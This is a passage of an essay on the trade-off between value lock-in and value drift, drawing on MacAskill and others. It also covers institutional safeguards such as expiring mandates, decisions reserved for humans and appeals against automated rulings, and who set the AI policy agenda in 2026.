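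In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal that people could approach without fully reaching. He wants a world with many different societies, where better ideas can win people over and few decisions are final.

He worries mainly about *lock-in*, a state in which a society's goals can no longer change in practice. Rulers have tried to make their subjects' values permanent before. The first emperor of China had books burned and scholars punished, but his dynasty lasted only 15 years after he unified the country in 221 BC. Rulers die, and their successors want other things. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. A society could store an exact description of its goals in many places, compare the copies to repair errors, and have AI systems enforce the goals for millions of years.

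Lock-in would be terrible if the goals were bad, and most past societies had goals that we now think were bad. But leaving everything open is also dangerous, because goals can *drift*, or change without anyone having a good reason to change them. If a goal has a 1% chance of disappearing this way each year, it has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. AI that shapes people's opinions could speed up drift.

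The two dangers call for opposite remedies, but a society can make some things permanent and leave others open to change. MacAskill describes a paradox in which people may have to lock in a few institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Germany's constitution does something like this. Parliament can amend most of it by a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but can't abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Combining the two seems the best answer available, since a mistake about housing or care does much less harm when the next generation can correct it.

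### Expiry dates, reserved decisions and appeals

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years. By then, according to his mortality tables, most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead. Madison replied that people would lose confidence in laws that were always about to end, and that later generations owe something for the improvements they inherit.

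The city could apply Jefferson's idea by making the planner's list of goals expire every five years unless residents renewed it. Essential services would have to continue while residents argued, or whoever drafted the new list could get almost anything approved, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Renewal can also become a habit, as it did when the US Congress gave parts of the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date and then extended them for years.

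A city can also reserve certain decisions for people. Anthropic's rules for its customers do something similar. Since 12 November 2026, they have required qualified human oversight when Claude is used for decisions about health, finances, legal rights, livelihoods or essential services, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Customers must also tell the people affected that they are using AI. These rules cover individual decisions, such as whether to give someone a loan. A city would also need to reserve decisions about goals, such as what the planner counts as good care, and give the people making them enough time to consider them before signing.

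Rights of appeal help people whom the general rules fail. European data protection law already lets people contest many significant decisions made by a machine alone and have a human review them. A widower could use such a right to ask for longer visits. But if he won, the other four thousand people would still get fifteen-minute visits. The city could require the council to reconsider a rule once enough appeals against it had succeeded, so that complaints about single cases could change the goal. Officials hearing the appeals would need some information that didn't come from the planner.

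### Who set the agenda for AI in 2026

Some of the year's main attempts to set an agenda for AI itself came from employees, executives and governments. Employees wrote an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The White House reached an accord with AI companies, and the United States and China began a dialogue.

There were good reasons to involve employees, who know things about the systems that outsiders don't, and governments, since only they can make agreements with other governments. But employees are a small and unusual part of any population. American voters can replace the president who negotiated the accord, though not the executives who joined him. Chinese citizens can't vote out their government, and nearly four fifths of the world's people live in neither country.

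A citizens' assembly could, for example, propose questions for the next round of US–China talks, and the two governments could agree to answer them publicly. This would come closer to Dahl's standard for control of the agenda. The governments could still say no, but they would have to explain why to people who took no part in the talks.
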